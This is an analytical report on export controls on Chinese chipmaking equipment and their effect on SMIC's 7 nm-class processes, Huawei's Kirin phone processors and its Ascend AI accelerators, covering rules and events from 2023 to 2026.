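Several companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. They said that without one, each seller had to spend many hours investigating its customers, and two sellers could reach different conclusions about the same fab. BIS replied that it generally shared their preference for naming companies on the Entity List. But it named no fabs in the October 2023 rule and warned that any list would be incomplete, so sellers would have to keep investigating.

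Another commenter doubted that Washington could control machines once they were in China, since a foundry could resell a whole production line to a military supplier. BIS answered that toolmakers usually have staff on site, among other safeguards. Toolmakers do have staff at most fabs, but the 2022 rule had removed American staff from the advanced ones, where diverted machines were most likely to end up.

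BIS now partly reversed that restriction by exempting individual Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries. Under this provision, an American engineer employed by ASML could again repair a Dutch scanner at an advanced Chinese fab if Dutch law allowed it. BIS did not want to give allied companies a reason to avoid hiring Americans, and it expected allied governments to set their own controls. But an American company still needed a licence to service the same machine.

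BIS also made its licence review policy more lenient. It would now presume approval under the fab rule where a foreign product outside American rules could do the same job, since a refusal would only shift the sale to a competitor. SMIC had less to gain from this than other Chinese fabs because its Entity List entry carried a separate licence requirement.

### Dutch licences and the partial revocation

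The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023, three days after the phone went on sale, but the timing was a coincidence. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) records that the minister had announced them to parliament on 8 March.

The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, requires a licence to export certain scanners, three kinds of deposition equipment, and the protective films used on EUV masks, along with the machines that make those films. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology. The order does not mention China or any node. The government expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

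Exporters could use their existing licences until the end of 2023, but shortly before then the Dutch government withdrew part of one held by ASML. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, confirms that the licence covered shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023 and that the change affected a small number of customers in China. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch acted under American pressure, and gives the price of the machines as €80 million to €90 million each.

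The phone may well have added to that pressure, but the revocation had little practical effect. It can only have stopped deliveries planned for late 2023, and ASML expected no material effect on its results for the year. ASML did not name the affected customers, so it is unclear whether SMIC was among them. The scanners were also better than SMIC needed for N+2, though their more accurate overlay would have helped with finer processes.

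### SMIC South and Huawei's chip licences

The step most directly connected with the phone came in late 2023. Alper and Freifeld (2024) report in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that the Commerce Department sent SMIC's American suppliers dozens of letters suspending permission to sell to SMIC South, the unit with SMIC's most advanced plant. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School had no doubt that the phone's chip was made there.

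The letters show that some American supply to the plant was still legal after the October 2022 rule. Companies could keep using older licences, which are generally valid for four years, so those issued in the first months after SMIC's listing would have lasted until late 2024 or early 2025. Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, chemicals and wafer-handling products, kept shipping to SMIC South until it received its letter. Reuters found no evidence that the company had broken any rule. The letters stopped millions of dollars' worth of its shipments, though many other suppliers had already stopped supplying the plant.

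Millions of dollars is a small sum for a fab, but a missing filter can stop a production line. Lita Shon-Roy of the market research firm Techcet told Reuters that SMIC South could probably get most chemicals and parts from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. A sudden loss of all American supplies might still interrupt SMIC South's production for three to nine months, depending on its stocks and whether it had already tested replacements.

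In the letters, BIS identified the plant and told licence holders to stop, so they no longer had to work out what it made to know whether the end-use rule applied. McCaul called the delay "negligent", which is fair at least because BIS could have suspended these licences when it issued the October 2022 rule.

In May 2024 the Commerce Department also withdrew some licences for sales to Huawei, including those that let Intel supply laptop processors and Qualcomm supply 4G phone chips. Republicans had demanded this since the teardown, and were angered again that April by a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor. The decision closed a gap in the controls on Huawei but did not restrict SMIC's fabs and, if anything, gave Huawei another reason to order from them.

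### The older scanners, September 2024

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands also began to require licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) gives security as the reason. In a later answer to parliament, the Dutch government said it had come to see these older machines as relevant to making advanced chips. The Kirin 9000S was good evidence of that, although TSMC had been making 7 nm chips with the same series of machines since 2018.

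ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) calls this a technical change. Because the Netherlands now controlled the scanners itself, the American zero de minimis provision no longer applied, and ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. The Dutch requirement was broader in that it covered all exports of the scanners outside the European Union, so ASML needed a licence even for a Chinese fab that made only older chips. ASML expected no effect on its sales, which suggests that it expected approval for most customers.

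### The foreign direct product rules of December 2024

The controls still left a large gap for machines that American companies built abroad, such as the etching chamber that Lam Research could sell from Malaysia. On 2 December 2024, BIS issued two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. Such rules require an American licence for a foreign-made machine because of the technology behind it, even if almost none of its parts are American. They can cover a machine because it contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

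One rule covers listed types of advanced equipment bound for China or another embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only for certain companies on the Entity List, initially sixteen, including SMIC. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, and 24 types of equipment to its controls. For SMIC, it replaced the "uniquely required" test with a presumption of denial for nearly everything.

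House Republicans had asked for a foreign direct product rule on SMIC in their first letter after the teardown. But by December 2024, BIS also had newer concerns, including Huawei's AI chips and the fabs in its network, so the phone was at most one of several causes.

For the named companies, an exporter now had to check only the buyer's name and the type of machine, rather than establish whether a fab made 14 nm or 28 nm chips. This was much easier to enforce, but it worked only for the companies and machines on the lists. A new, unlisted company could still buy an unlisted machine by saying that it made older chips, so BIS kept the node-based rule as well. BIS also told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one facility, which dealt with the suspected wafer bridge between two SMIC fabs.

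BIS exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, leaving export decisions to their governments. Direct sales by ASML from the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron from Japan were therefore not covered. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt, so the rules applied to American toolmakers' factories in Asia and to the Korean suppliers that CSIS's sources had described as replacing American ones.

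In January 2025 BIS turned to foundries outside China, after TSMC-made dies had been found in Huawei's AI processors. It told foundries to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and a customer's statement that its chip was harmless was no longer enough. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the customer is an approved designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Huawei's Kirin 9000 had 15.3 billion, so the limit leaves room for ordinary phone processors from other designers.

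### Sales and servicing after the new rules

China continued to buy large amounts of chipmaking equipment despite the tighter controls. The five largest toolmakers sold it $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to a study by the House Select Committee. China's share of ASML's system sales was 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 49 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2024, then fell to 27 percent in the last quarter of that year.

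Part of this was a backlog of earlier orders, and part was buying ahead of new restrictions. The totals cover every kind of fab, including foreign-owned ones, and ASML's include dry scanners that no government had restricted, so they don't show how many machines reached SMIC's 7 nm line. But they show that the measures left the trade in equipment for older chips largely open, which matters because a 7 nm fab can use most of the same machines.

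SemiAnalysis estimated, without confirmation, that SMIC already had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners in 2023. Blocking further sales would limit SMIC's expansion, but it could keep using the scanners it had for as long as it could maintain them. Scanners need replacement parts, software and regular adjustment, and multipatterning leaves little room for overlay drift.

Dutch law covers servicing only indirectly. The government told parliament that it controls services by controlling exports of specially designed parts, software and technology. An engineer already in China who can work without such exports may therefore not need a licence. Computable (2024), a Dutch technology magazine, reports that until September 2024 companies could export and maintain the older DUV machines without a licence. Dutch law therefore did not restrict maintenance of the scanner series best suited to SMIC's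 7 nm process for a year after the phone appeared, though American rules still applied to American parts.

Even after that, the change was gradual, because the Dutch amendment in Staatscourant (2024) kept the old rules for licences the government had already granted. On 15 January 2025, the government published the next amendment, in Staatscourant (2025), which extended the licence requirement again from 1 April but kept the same protection.

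## What SMIC made next, 2024 to 2026

Since the Kirin 9000S, Huawei has launched at least one new flagship processor a year, and SMIC has apparently made all of them. Each chip was another test of the controls, under tighter rules than in 2023. Huawei stayed on the same SMIC process for a little over two years and then moved to a better one. If the controls had been wearing down SMIC's advanced line, the new phones should have gone back to older or foreign chips.

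| Processor | First phone | Process | Die area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro, August 2023 | N+2 | 107 mm² |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70, April 2024 | N+2 | about 120 mm² |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70, November 2024 | N+2 | about 140 mm² |
| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80, late 2025 | N+3 | about 140 mm² |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate XT 2, September 2026 | N+3 and N+2, stacked | two dies of 121 mm² |

The area of the Kirin 9010 is inferred from a report that its successor was 15 percent larger.

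### Two more chips on N+2

According to Fortune (2024), experts had thought the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off because Huawei and its suppliers would struggle to make advanced chips at scale. Huawei began selling the Pura 70 less than eight months after the Mate 60 Pro, and TechInsights found a new processor in it, the Kirin 9010. Sohail reports in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that SMIC made the chip on the same 7 nm process as the Kirin 9000S.

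The Mate 70 used the Kirin 9020. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reports that the chip's smallest features were the same size as before. HiSilicon had changed the layout instead. PhoneArena's earlier *SMIC, Huawei use DUV to create 6nm Kirin 9100* was wrong about both the node and the name.

HiSilicon also made the Kirin 9020 about 30 percent larger than the Kirin 9000S. At the 50 percent yield estimated in 2023, a wafer held about 275 good Kirin 9000S dies. At the same defect density, it would hold about 170 good Kirin 9020 dies.

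### N+3

SMIC had announced no successor to N+2, so before the Mate 80's release people guessed that its chip would use 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, identified the Kirin 9030's process as N+3, a scaled-down development of SMIC's 7 nm technology. TechInsights said the chip represented China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

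Detailed dimensions became public in June 2026, when Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030 Pro. For comparison, they cut up a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC made on N6, its 7 nm process with some EUV layers.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
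| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives the relative area of a cell that is a fixed number of gates wide. From N+2 to N+3, the ratio is

(57 × 228) / (63 × 252) = 0.82

so the same cell takes up 18 percent less area. The finished chips agree with this. A middle-sized processor core whose design had hardly changed shrank by about 22 percent, some of it probably through better layout, and a block of cache memory shrank by 18 percent.

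Part of the gain came from finer wires. A pitch of 32.5 nm is below what SADP can reach, so the lowest wiring layer needs SAQP. SMIC also moved the contact that connects each gate to the wiring. On N6 this contact sits beside the transistor and takes up extra room, while on N+3 it sits directly above the channel.

Comparing TSMC's N6 with SMIC's N+3 is useful for judging the controls, because the two processes have nearly the same density but only TSMC could buy EUV machines. SMIC had to use quadruple patterning for wires where TSMC needed only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner saw some of the effects under the microscope. The lowest wires on N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, and their trenches narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. SMIC also seems to offer designers less choice. TSMC offers dense cells with two fins per transistor and faster cells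 with three, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the logic of the Kirin 9030.

In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that without EUV, poor yields would keep SMIC from making more advanced chips in commercially meaningful volume (Fortune, 2024). Less than two years later, Huawei's flagship phones contained chips made with SMIC's N+3 process. The number of these chips SMIC has made and their yield are unknown.

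SMIC's release dates give little sign that the tighter rules slowed it. Its first 7 nm chips appeared in July 2021, if MinerVa was right, followed by its first N+2 phone chip in August 2023 and its first N+3 phone chip in late 2025. Both intervals are a little over two years, and N+3 was the bigger step, since N+2 had barely changed the dimensions of N+1. But SMIC already owned many of the scanners it needed, and it may have started work on N+3 before the rules changed. The effect of lacking EUV is clearer in the density gain. SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3 raised density by about 22 percent, while TSMC's move from 7 to 5 nm raised it by about half in a similar time.

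### The 5 nm label

TechInsights wrote that N+3 was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the performance of N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class technology". People on either side of the argument can cite TechInsights, but the two statements don't strictly conflict, because the first is about dimensions and the second is about performance.

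The dimensions support the first statement. N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Only its tightest wire pitch comes close, at 32.5 nm compared with about 30 nm for TSMC.

Ahmad and Wagner calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, using a standard formula that gives a simple logic gate a weight of 60 percent and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, a weight of 40 percent. Huawei gives a figure of about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which is made on the same process. That would put N+3 ahead of TSMC's 5 nm, but Huawei evidently counts differently, so its figure can fairly be compared only with others it has calculated in the same way.

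By December 2026, no Huawei chip was dense enough to count as the "true 5nm" chip that Patel and colleagues had forecast. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, now calls N+3 the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm process.

### Finer wires than Intel's

Ahmad and Wagner drew attention to their teardown by pointing out that the tightest wires on N+3 are closer together than those in Panther Lake, Intel's newest processor, which Intel makes on its 18A process with a wire pitch of 36 nm.

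These wires only connect transistors within a cell, and a chip's density also depends on the gates and the layers above. Intel has less need to pack these wires tightly because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip, leaving more room at the front for signal wires. 18A allows a pitch of 32 nm, but Intel chose looser, faster cells for Panther Lake. Although SMIC is printing finer wires than Intel, N+3 is still 38 percent less dense than the densest cells 18A offers.

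### Speed and power

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships that were three years old by mid-2026, but is further behind in efficiency. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as the Cortex-X2, which Arm designed in 2021. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, making it more than five times as efficient.

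SMIC is responsible for only part of that gap. Ahmad and Wagner also compared the chip with Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop processor whose fast core is 57 percent faster than Huawei's at a similar 4.5 watts. The M1 core does 35 percent more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, and the rest of the difference implies a clock about 16 percent faster. The manufacturing process affects the clock directly, through the voltage the transistors need at a given speed. It also affects the design, because a denser process gives engineers more transistors for each core.

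The chip's graphics unit is 70 to 79 percent faster than the Kirin 9020's and, in one common test, slightly ahead of the one in Apple's 2022 phone chip. Current flagships are about two and a half times as fast in that test. The smallest processor cores became 45 percent more efficient at integer work, but the mid-sized ones became 7 percent less efficient.

### How much further DUV could go

Ahmad and Wagner projected what SMIC might do after N+3, though their projections are not SMIC's plans. A possible N+4 would reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm and the cell height to 198 nm, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm.

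N+4 would again shrink the cell by 18 percent, but with more difficulty. On N+3, the second and third wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can only just produce. On N+4, the third layer's pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm, which would require SAQP. The second layer, at 36 nm, would probably need it too, unless SMIC gave up some flexibility in how designers connect the cells. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 and cost more. Even if it took only two years, it would reach phones seven years after TSMC's 5 nm.

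After that, SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the chip, as Intel has. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that an N+5 process built this way could reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, with looser spacing for some of the wiring on the front. To do this, SMIC would have to thin each wafer, build wiring on its back and align it with the transistors on the other side.

### LogicFolding and the Kirin 9050 Pro

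Huawei can also fit more transistors into a phone by stacking two dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding and presented at a conference in May 2026. Tingbo He (2026), the head of Huawei's chip business, explains the reasoning in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. In a modern processor, sending signals along wires often takes more energy than switching the transistors. Engineers can shorten the wires by splitting a circuit between two dies and bonding them face to face. A signal that used to travel hundreds of micrometres sideways then travels a few micrometres to the other die. The copper pads that join the dies are 1.5 micrometres apart, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced chips on sale.

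The first chip of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2. TechNode (2026) reports Huawei's claim that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. The 238 million figure includes the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. The density per layer is 119 million, lower than in the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. The two dies total about 241 mm² of silicon, roughly 70 percent more than before. Huawei fitted more transistors into the phone by using more silicon, so SMIC did not have to pack them more tightly.

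The extra transistors also explain much of the improvement in efficiency. Huawei measured 66 percent less power in the neural-network unit than on the Kirin 9030 Pro, for the same work. The power that a circuit uses while computing is

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Huawei cut the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and the frequency by 63 percent. Those two changes alone would have brought power down to about 15 percent of its old level, but it fell only to 34 percent, so α × C must have roughly doubled. That fits the design, because Huawei replaced one large core and two small ones with four large ones. Many circuits running slowly at low voltage can do the same work for less energy than a few running fast. Shorter wires help as well, but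 much of the saving comes from having more silicon to spread the work over.

Independent teardowns soon followed. IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, which show two dies of identical size, one mainly for computing and one for memory. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the computing die is made on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

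The teardowns also give reason to question how much logic Huawei really folded. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, points out that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. The American company AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a second die. Huawei's version goes further, because each major block spans both dies and the connections are much denser. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that calculate are on the upper die, and the cache they use is directly below them. Tingbo He calls this first version deliberately conservative. Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm would license the patents, which suggests that Qualcomm sees some value in the idea.

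Yield may be the main difficulty. Tingbo He favours bonding whole wafers before cutting them, because fab equipment can align wafers more accurately than single dies. But the fab cannot pick out the working dies before bonding, so it may bond a good die to a bad one. If half the dies on each wafer work and the defects are unrelated, only a quarter of the stacks will work. IT之家 cites an online analyst who also suspects a low overall yield and notes that, within the Mate 90 series, Huawei uses the chip only in the most expensive models.

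Huawei advertised 42 percent better performance for the Mate XT 2 than for a phone with the older Kirin 9020, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), so the gain includes the move from N+2 to N+3. Compared with the Kirin 9030 Pro, the fastest core gained 18 percent in a Huawei test based on everyday apps. The research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, estimated that Huawei was about three years behind Apple, down from four with the previous chip.

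On the day of Huawei's launch, Xiaomi, another Chinese company, announced a phone with a 3 nm processor of its own design. That processor runs at up to 4.35 GHz, compared with 3.1 GHz for Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. No Chinese fab is known to make 3 nm chips, so Xiaomi must have had access to a foreign foundry, as Huawei did until 2020.

### "US-made components"

Huawei also said that the Kirin 9050 Pro was free of US-made components. It had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019 (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). The 2026 claim is probably true, since a chip that HiSilicon designs and SMIC makes has no obvious place for an American component, but it is little help in judging the fab controls. Huawei could have made the same claim about the Kirin 9000S, although Fortune reported that American equipment had helped to make it.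 Teardowns of the Kirin 9050 Pro cannot settle whether SMIC still relies on such equipment.

Huawei's phones still contain foreign parts. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the package of the Kirin 9030 Pro. That generation of memory entered volume production only in 2022, so Huawei cannot have stockpiled it before the 2020 restrictions. Some of the more expensive versions had memory from CXMT, a Chinese company, so Huawei has at least begun to replace its foreign suppliers.

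### A second 7 nm fab

In early 2026 SMIC was the only company in China that could make 7 nm chips. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), based on four anonymous sources, reports that Huali, the foundry business of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai and planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Huawei and SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that Huawei backs, were helping. Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors that had lost access to TSMC, was already using Huali's line for a prototype.

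Reuters could not find out how Huali had developed the process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. They don't give a source, but heise online, in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, also considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. A licence would help explain how Huali could start research in 2025 and have a customer's prototype under way by March 2026.

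The plant is Fab 6, which Chinese media reported in 2021 was planning to move from 28 nm to 14 nm. In March 2026 its official products were still 22 and 28 nm chips, so suppliers could legally have sold it machines that also work at 7 nm. DIGITIMES reported that the US Commerce Department sent letters to several large toolmakers in May 2026 about Hua Hong's 7 nm work. Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions on SMIC alone will matter less as its methods spread to other fabs.

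### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese fabs have had more trouble replacing their scanners. In March 2026 SMIC was still using ASML's immersion machines for its 7 nm chips, according to Reuters. SiCarrier's work with Huali shows that Chinese toolmakers are getting into advanced fabs, but Reuters could not establish which companies had supplied the major equipment.

Huawei is also working on EUV. PhoneArena's *Huawei to power up its Kirin AP for the Pura X unicorn* describes tests of a light source that uses a laser and an electrical discharge to produce the 13.5 nm light that EUV requires. A working scanner also needs mirrors that reflect this light accurately, a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre, and enough power to process wafers at a useful speed.

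Huawei does not seem to expect such a machine soon. In September 2026 Tingbo He still said Huawei could not get EUV, and presented LogicFolding as the way forward for years to come. Ahmad and Wagner converted Huawei's published roadmap to their own way of counting and found that density rises to 215 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030, then jumps to 295 million in 2031. They think the jump would require a third layer of logic, much more aggressive use of DUV, or EUV for some layers.

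## From phone chips to AI chips

BIS justified the October 2022 rule by citing AI and military computing, which need different things from a fab than phones do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are primarily about the computing power behind advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves. Many military uses need few chips. At the 50 percent yield that CSIS's sources gave for 2023, a dozen wafers would hold more than 3,000 working chips like the Kirin 9000S, enough to meet much of a missile programme's needs. AI companies need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the processors that train and run their models. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators on the same family of processes as the phone chips, but the Ascend dies are several times larger.

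### Large dies and defects

Patel said on ChinaTalk in 2023 that chipmakers first use a new process for small phone chips and then work up to the massive ones in data centres. They do this because larger dies have more defects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies, each about 665 mm², or six times the size of the Kirin 9000S. The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each.

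The table applies the yield formula used earlier for the phone chip, in which the share of flawless dies falls exponentially with area.

| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9000S, 107 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, about 660 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (50% yield on the phone chip) | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.09 (TSMC's 7 nm in volume production) | 91% | 70% | 55% |

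A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the largest size, so at 0.65 defects per cm² a fab would get roughly one flawless die per wafer. Reducing the defect density to 0.3 per cm² would raise the output of phone chips by less than half, but it would raise the output of flawless 910C dies tenfold. A modest error in the estimate of SMIC's phone chip yield therefore leads to a much larger error in the estimate for AI chips. Epoch AI's example assumes a 70 percent yield on the Kirin 9020, which implies 12 percent on an 800 mm² die.

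An accelerator can work with some defects. Much of its area consists of copies of the same computing core, so designers can include a few more than the product needs, and the manufacturer can switch off the faulty ones. For example, a 6.6 cm² die might have 32 cores covering 4.6 cm² and need any 28 of them. The other 2 cm², which connects the cores to each other and to memory, has no spares. At 0.65 defects per cm², tolerating up to four faulty cores would raise the share of usable dies from 1 percent to 23 percent. At 0.3 defects per cm², the share would rise from 14 percent to 54 percent.

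The company can also sell dies with fewer working cores as a cheaper version, but a defect in the part without spares still ruins the die. At 0.65 defects per cm², that part is free of defects on only 27 percent of dies, so selling cut-down versions could not raise the usable share above 27 percent.

Joining smaller dies also reduces wasted silicon. At 0.3 defects per cm², 9 percent of 800 mm² dies would be flawless, compared with 30 percent of 400 mm² dies. A manufacturer that tests the small dies and joins only the good ones can therefore use 30 percent of its silicon instead of 9 percent. Some chips then fail during packaging, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the older Ascends did. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve yield. The 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did.

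### How many Ascends, and whose dies

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It built the 2026 figure from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, with a cheaper kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply;
- 430,000 of the 910C, with Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through smuggling;
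- 320,000 of the 950DT, three quarters of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and the rest with smuggled memory.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but the match is weaker support than it appears because the 950PR figure also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a lower number for those plans, citing unnamed people who said that Huawei would produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That figure includes dies already in inventory and allows for Huawei's own yield estimates. Since the 910C and the 950 each take two dies, it would be enough for only about 800,000 of those chips.

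The SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) forecast 805,000 chips for 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. It put the 2024 total at 507,000, mostly the older, single-die 910B. These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own data, and Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its modelling, so the two sources' closely matching figures for 2025 may not be independent.

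SMIC made only some of the dies in these chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that TechInsights later took apart a 910C and found dies made by TSMC.

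By SemiAnalysis's numbers, the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies in total. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, the TSMC dies alone could have supplied them all. They did not, since SMIC was also making Ascend dies and SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026. The shipments don't show how many dies SMIC contributed. SMIC probably made them on N+2, since N+3 did not appear in a product until late 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node* had relayed a Bloomberg report that Ascend would stay at 7 nm until at least 2026.

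The 2023 forecast that Chinese companies would have large numbers of AI processors as good as Nvidia's A100 within two years was correct, but a large part of the silicon came from TSMC in Taiwan.

### Could SMIC make more?

Published yields for SMIC's AI dies are even scarcer than those for its phone chips. The clearest figure is for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of about 20 percent at SMIC and adds that some of the rejected dies could still serve as lower-end products.

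A 20 percent yield could mean that SMIC's process had hardly improved since 2023 or that it had improved greatly. The figure is close to the 23 percent in the example above, which assumes spare cores and the defect density estimated for the phone chip in 2023. But if Cambricon's dies were as large as those of the 910C and had no spare cores, the same yield would imply only about 0.24 defects per cm², far below the 2023 estimate.

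In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called SMIC's yields poor and attributed this to an immature process, the export controls and the size of the dies. But they argued that SMIC had enough capacity. They expected it to produce 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC gave only a small part of this to Ascend because phone chips made better business sense. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its wafers.

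That claim holds at Cambricon's yield. If 20 percent of the 910C's dies are usable, a million of them take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 9 percent of SMIC's capacity in 2026. At a 1 percent yield, they would take more than SMIC's entire capacity.

Huawei could also give up some phone production to make more AI chips. Patel and colleagues saw no strategic reason for SMIC to make phone processors while other Chinese phone companies could still get theirs from TSMC. Huawei's phone chips take about 9,700 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield. At a 20 percent yield, the same wafers could provide the dies for about 900,000 910Cs a year, before packaging losses. Huawei would lose its phone business, but the government would have this option if it cared only about AI.

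In March 2026, TechInsights was much more pessimistic about SMIC's newer process, N+3. It expected yields to stay too low for data-centre AI chips to be viable, because the process was new and constrained by the limits of DUV. It thought China might keep developing N+3 for national pride rather than commercial success.

Epoch AI, however, says the Ascend 950 is made on N+3 and the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when TechInsights published its view. If that is right, Huawei was already doing what TechInsights considered unviable. Both accounts could still be right about yield, since the 950's dies are well below the maximum size of about 850 mm² and a chip can reach customers despite poor yield.

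Low yield is also less of a commercial problem for AI chips than for phone chips, and mainly limits how many can be made. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. Even if only 7 percent of them worked, the two dies in each chip would cost about $1,900 at a wafer price of $10,000. Huawei was asking more than $37,000 for an accelerator card with the 950DT in September 2026, so it could pay several times as much for the silicon and still have plenty of room for profit.

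Low yield alone would not have been enough to prevent Huawei from getting the 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips that Epoch AI estimates were produced. Those chips need about 2.1 million good dies, which would take around 4,000 wafers a month at 30 percent yield or 17,000 at 7 percent. Either would fit within SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's total capacity, though nobody has published how much of that capacity can run N+3. Phones and other companies' AI chips also need wafers, so SMIC may have had enough capacity for Huawei but not for all of China's demand.

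Ascend chips also take a long time to make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing the packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. A longer cycle slows improvement as well as delivery, because each attempt to fix defects takes longer to show results.

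### Memory

Both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think Huawei's tightest limit is memory, not SMIC's wafers. An accelerator needs data as fast as it can calculate, so most use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacked DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

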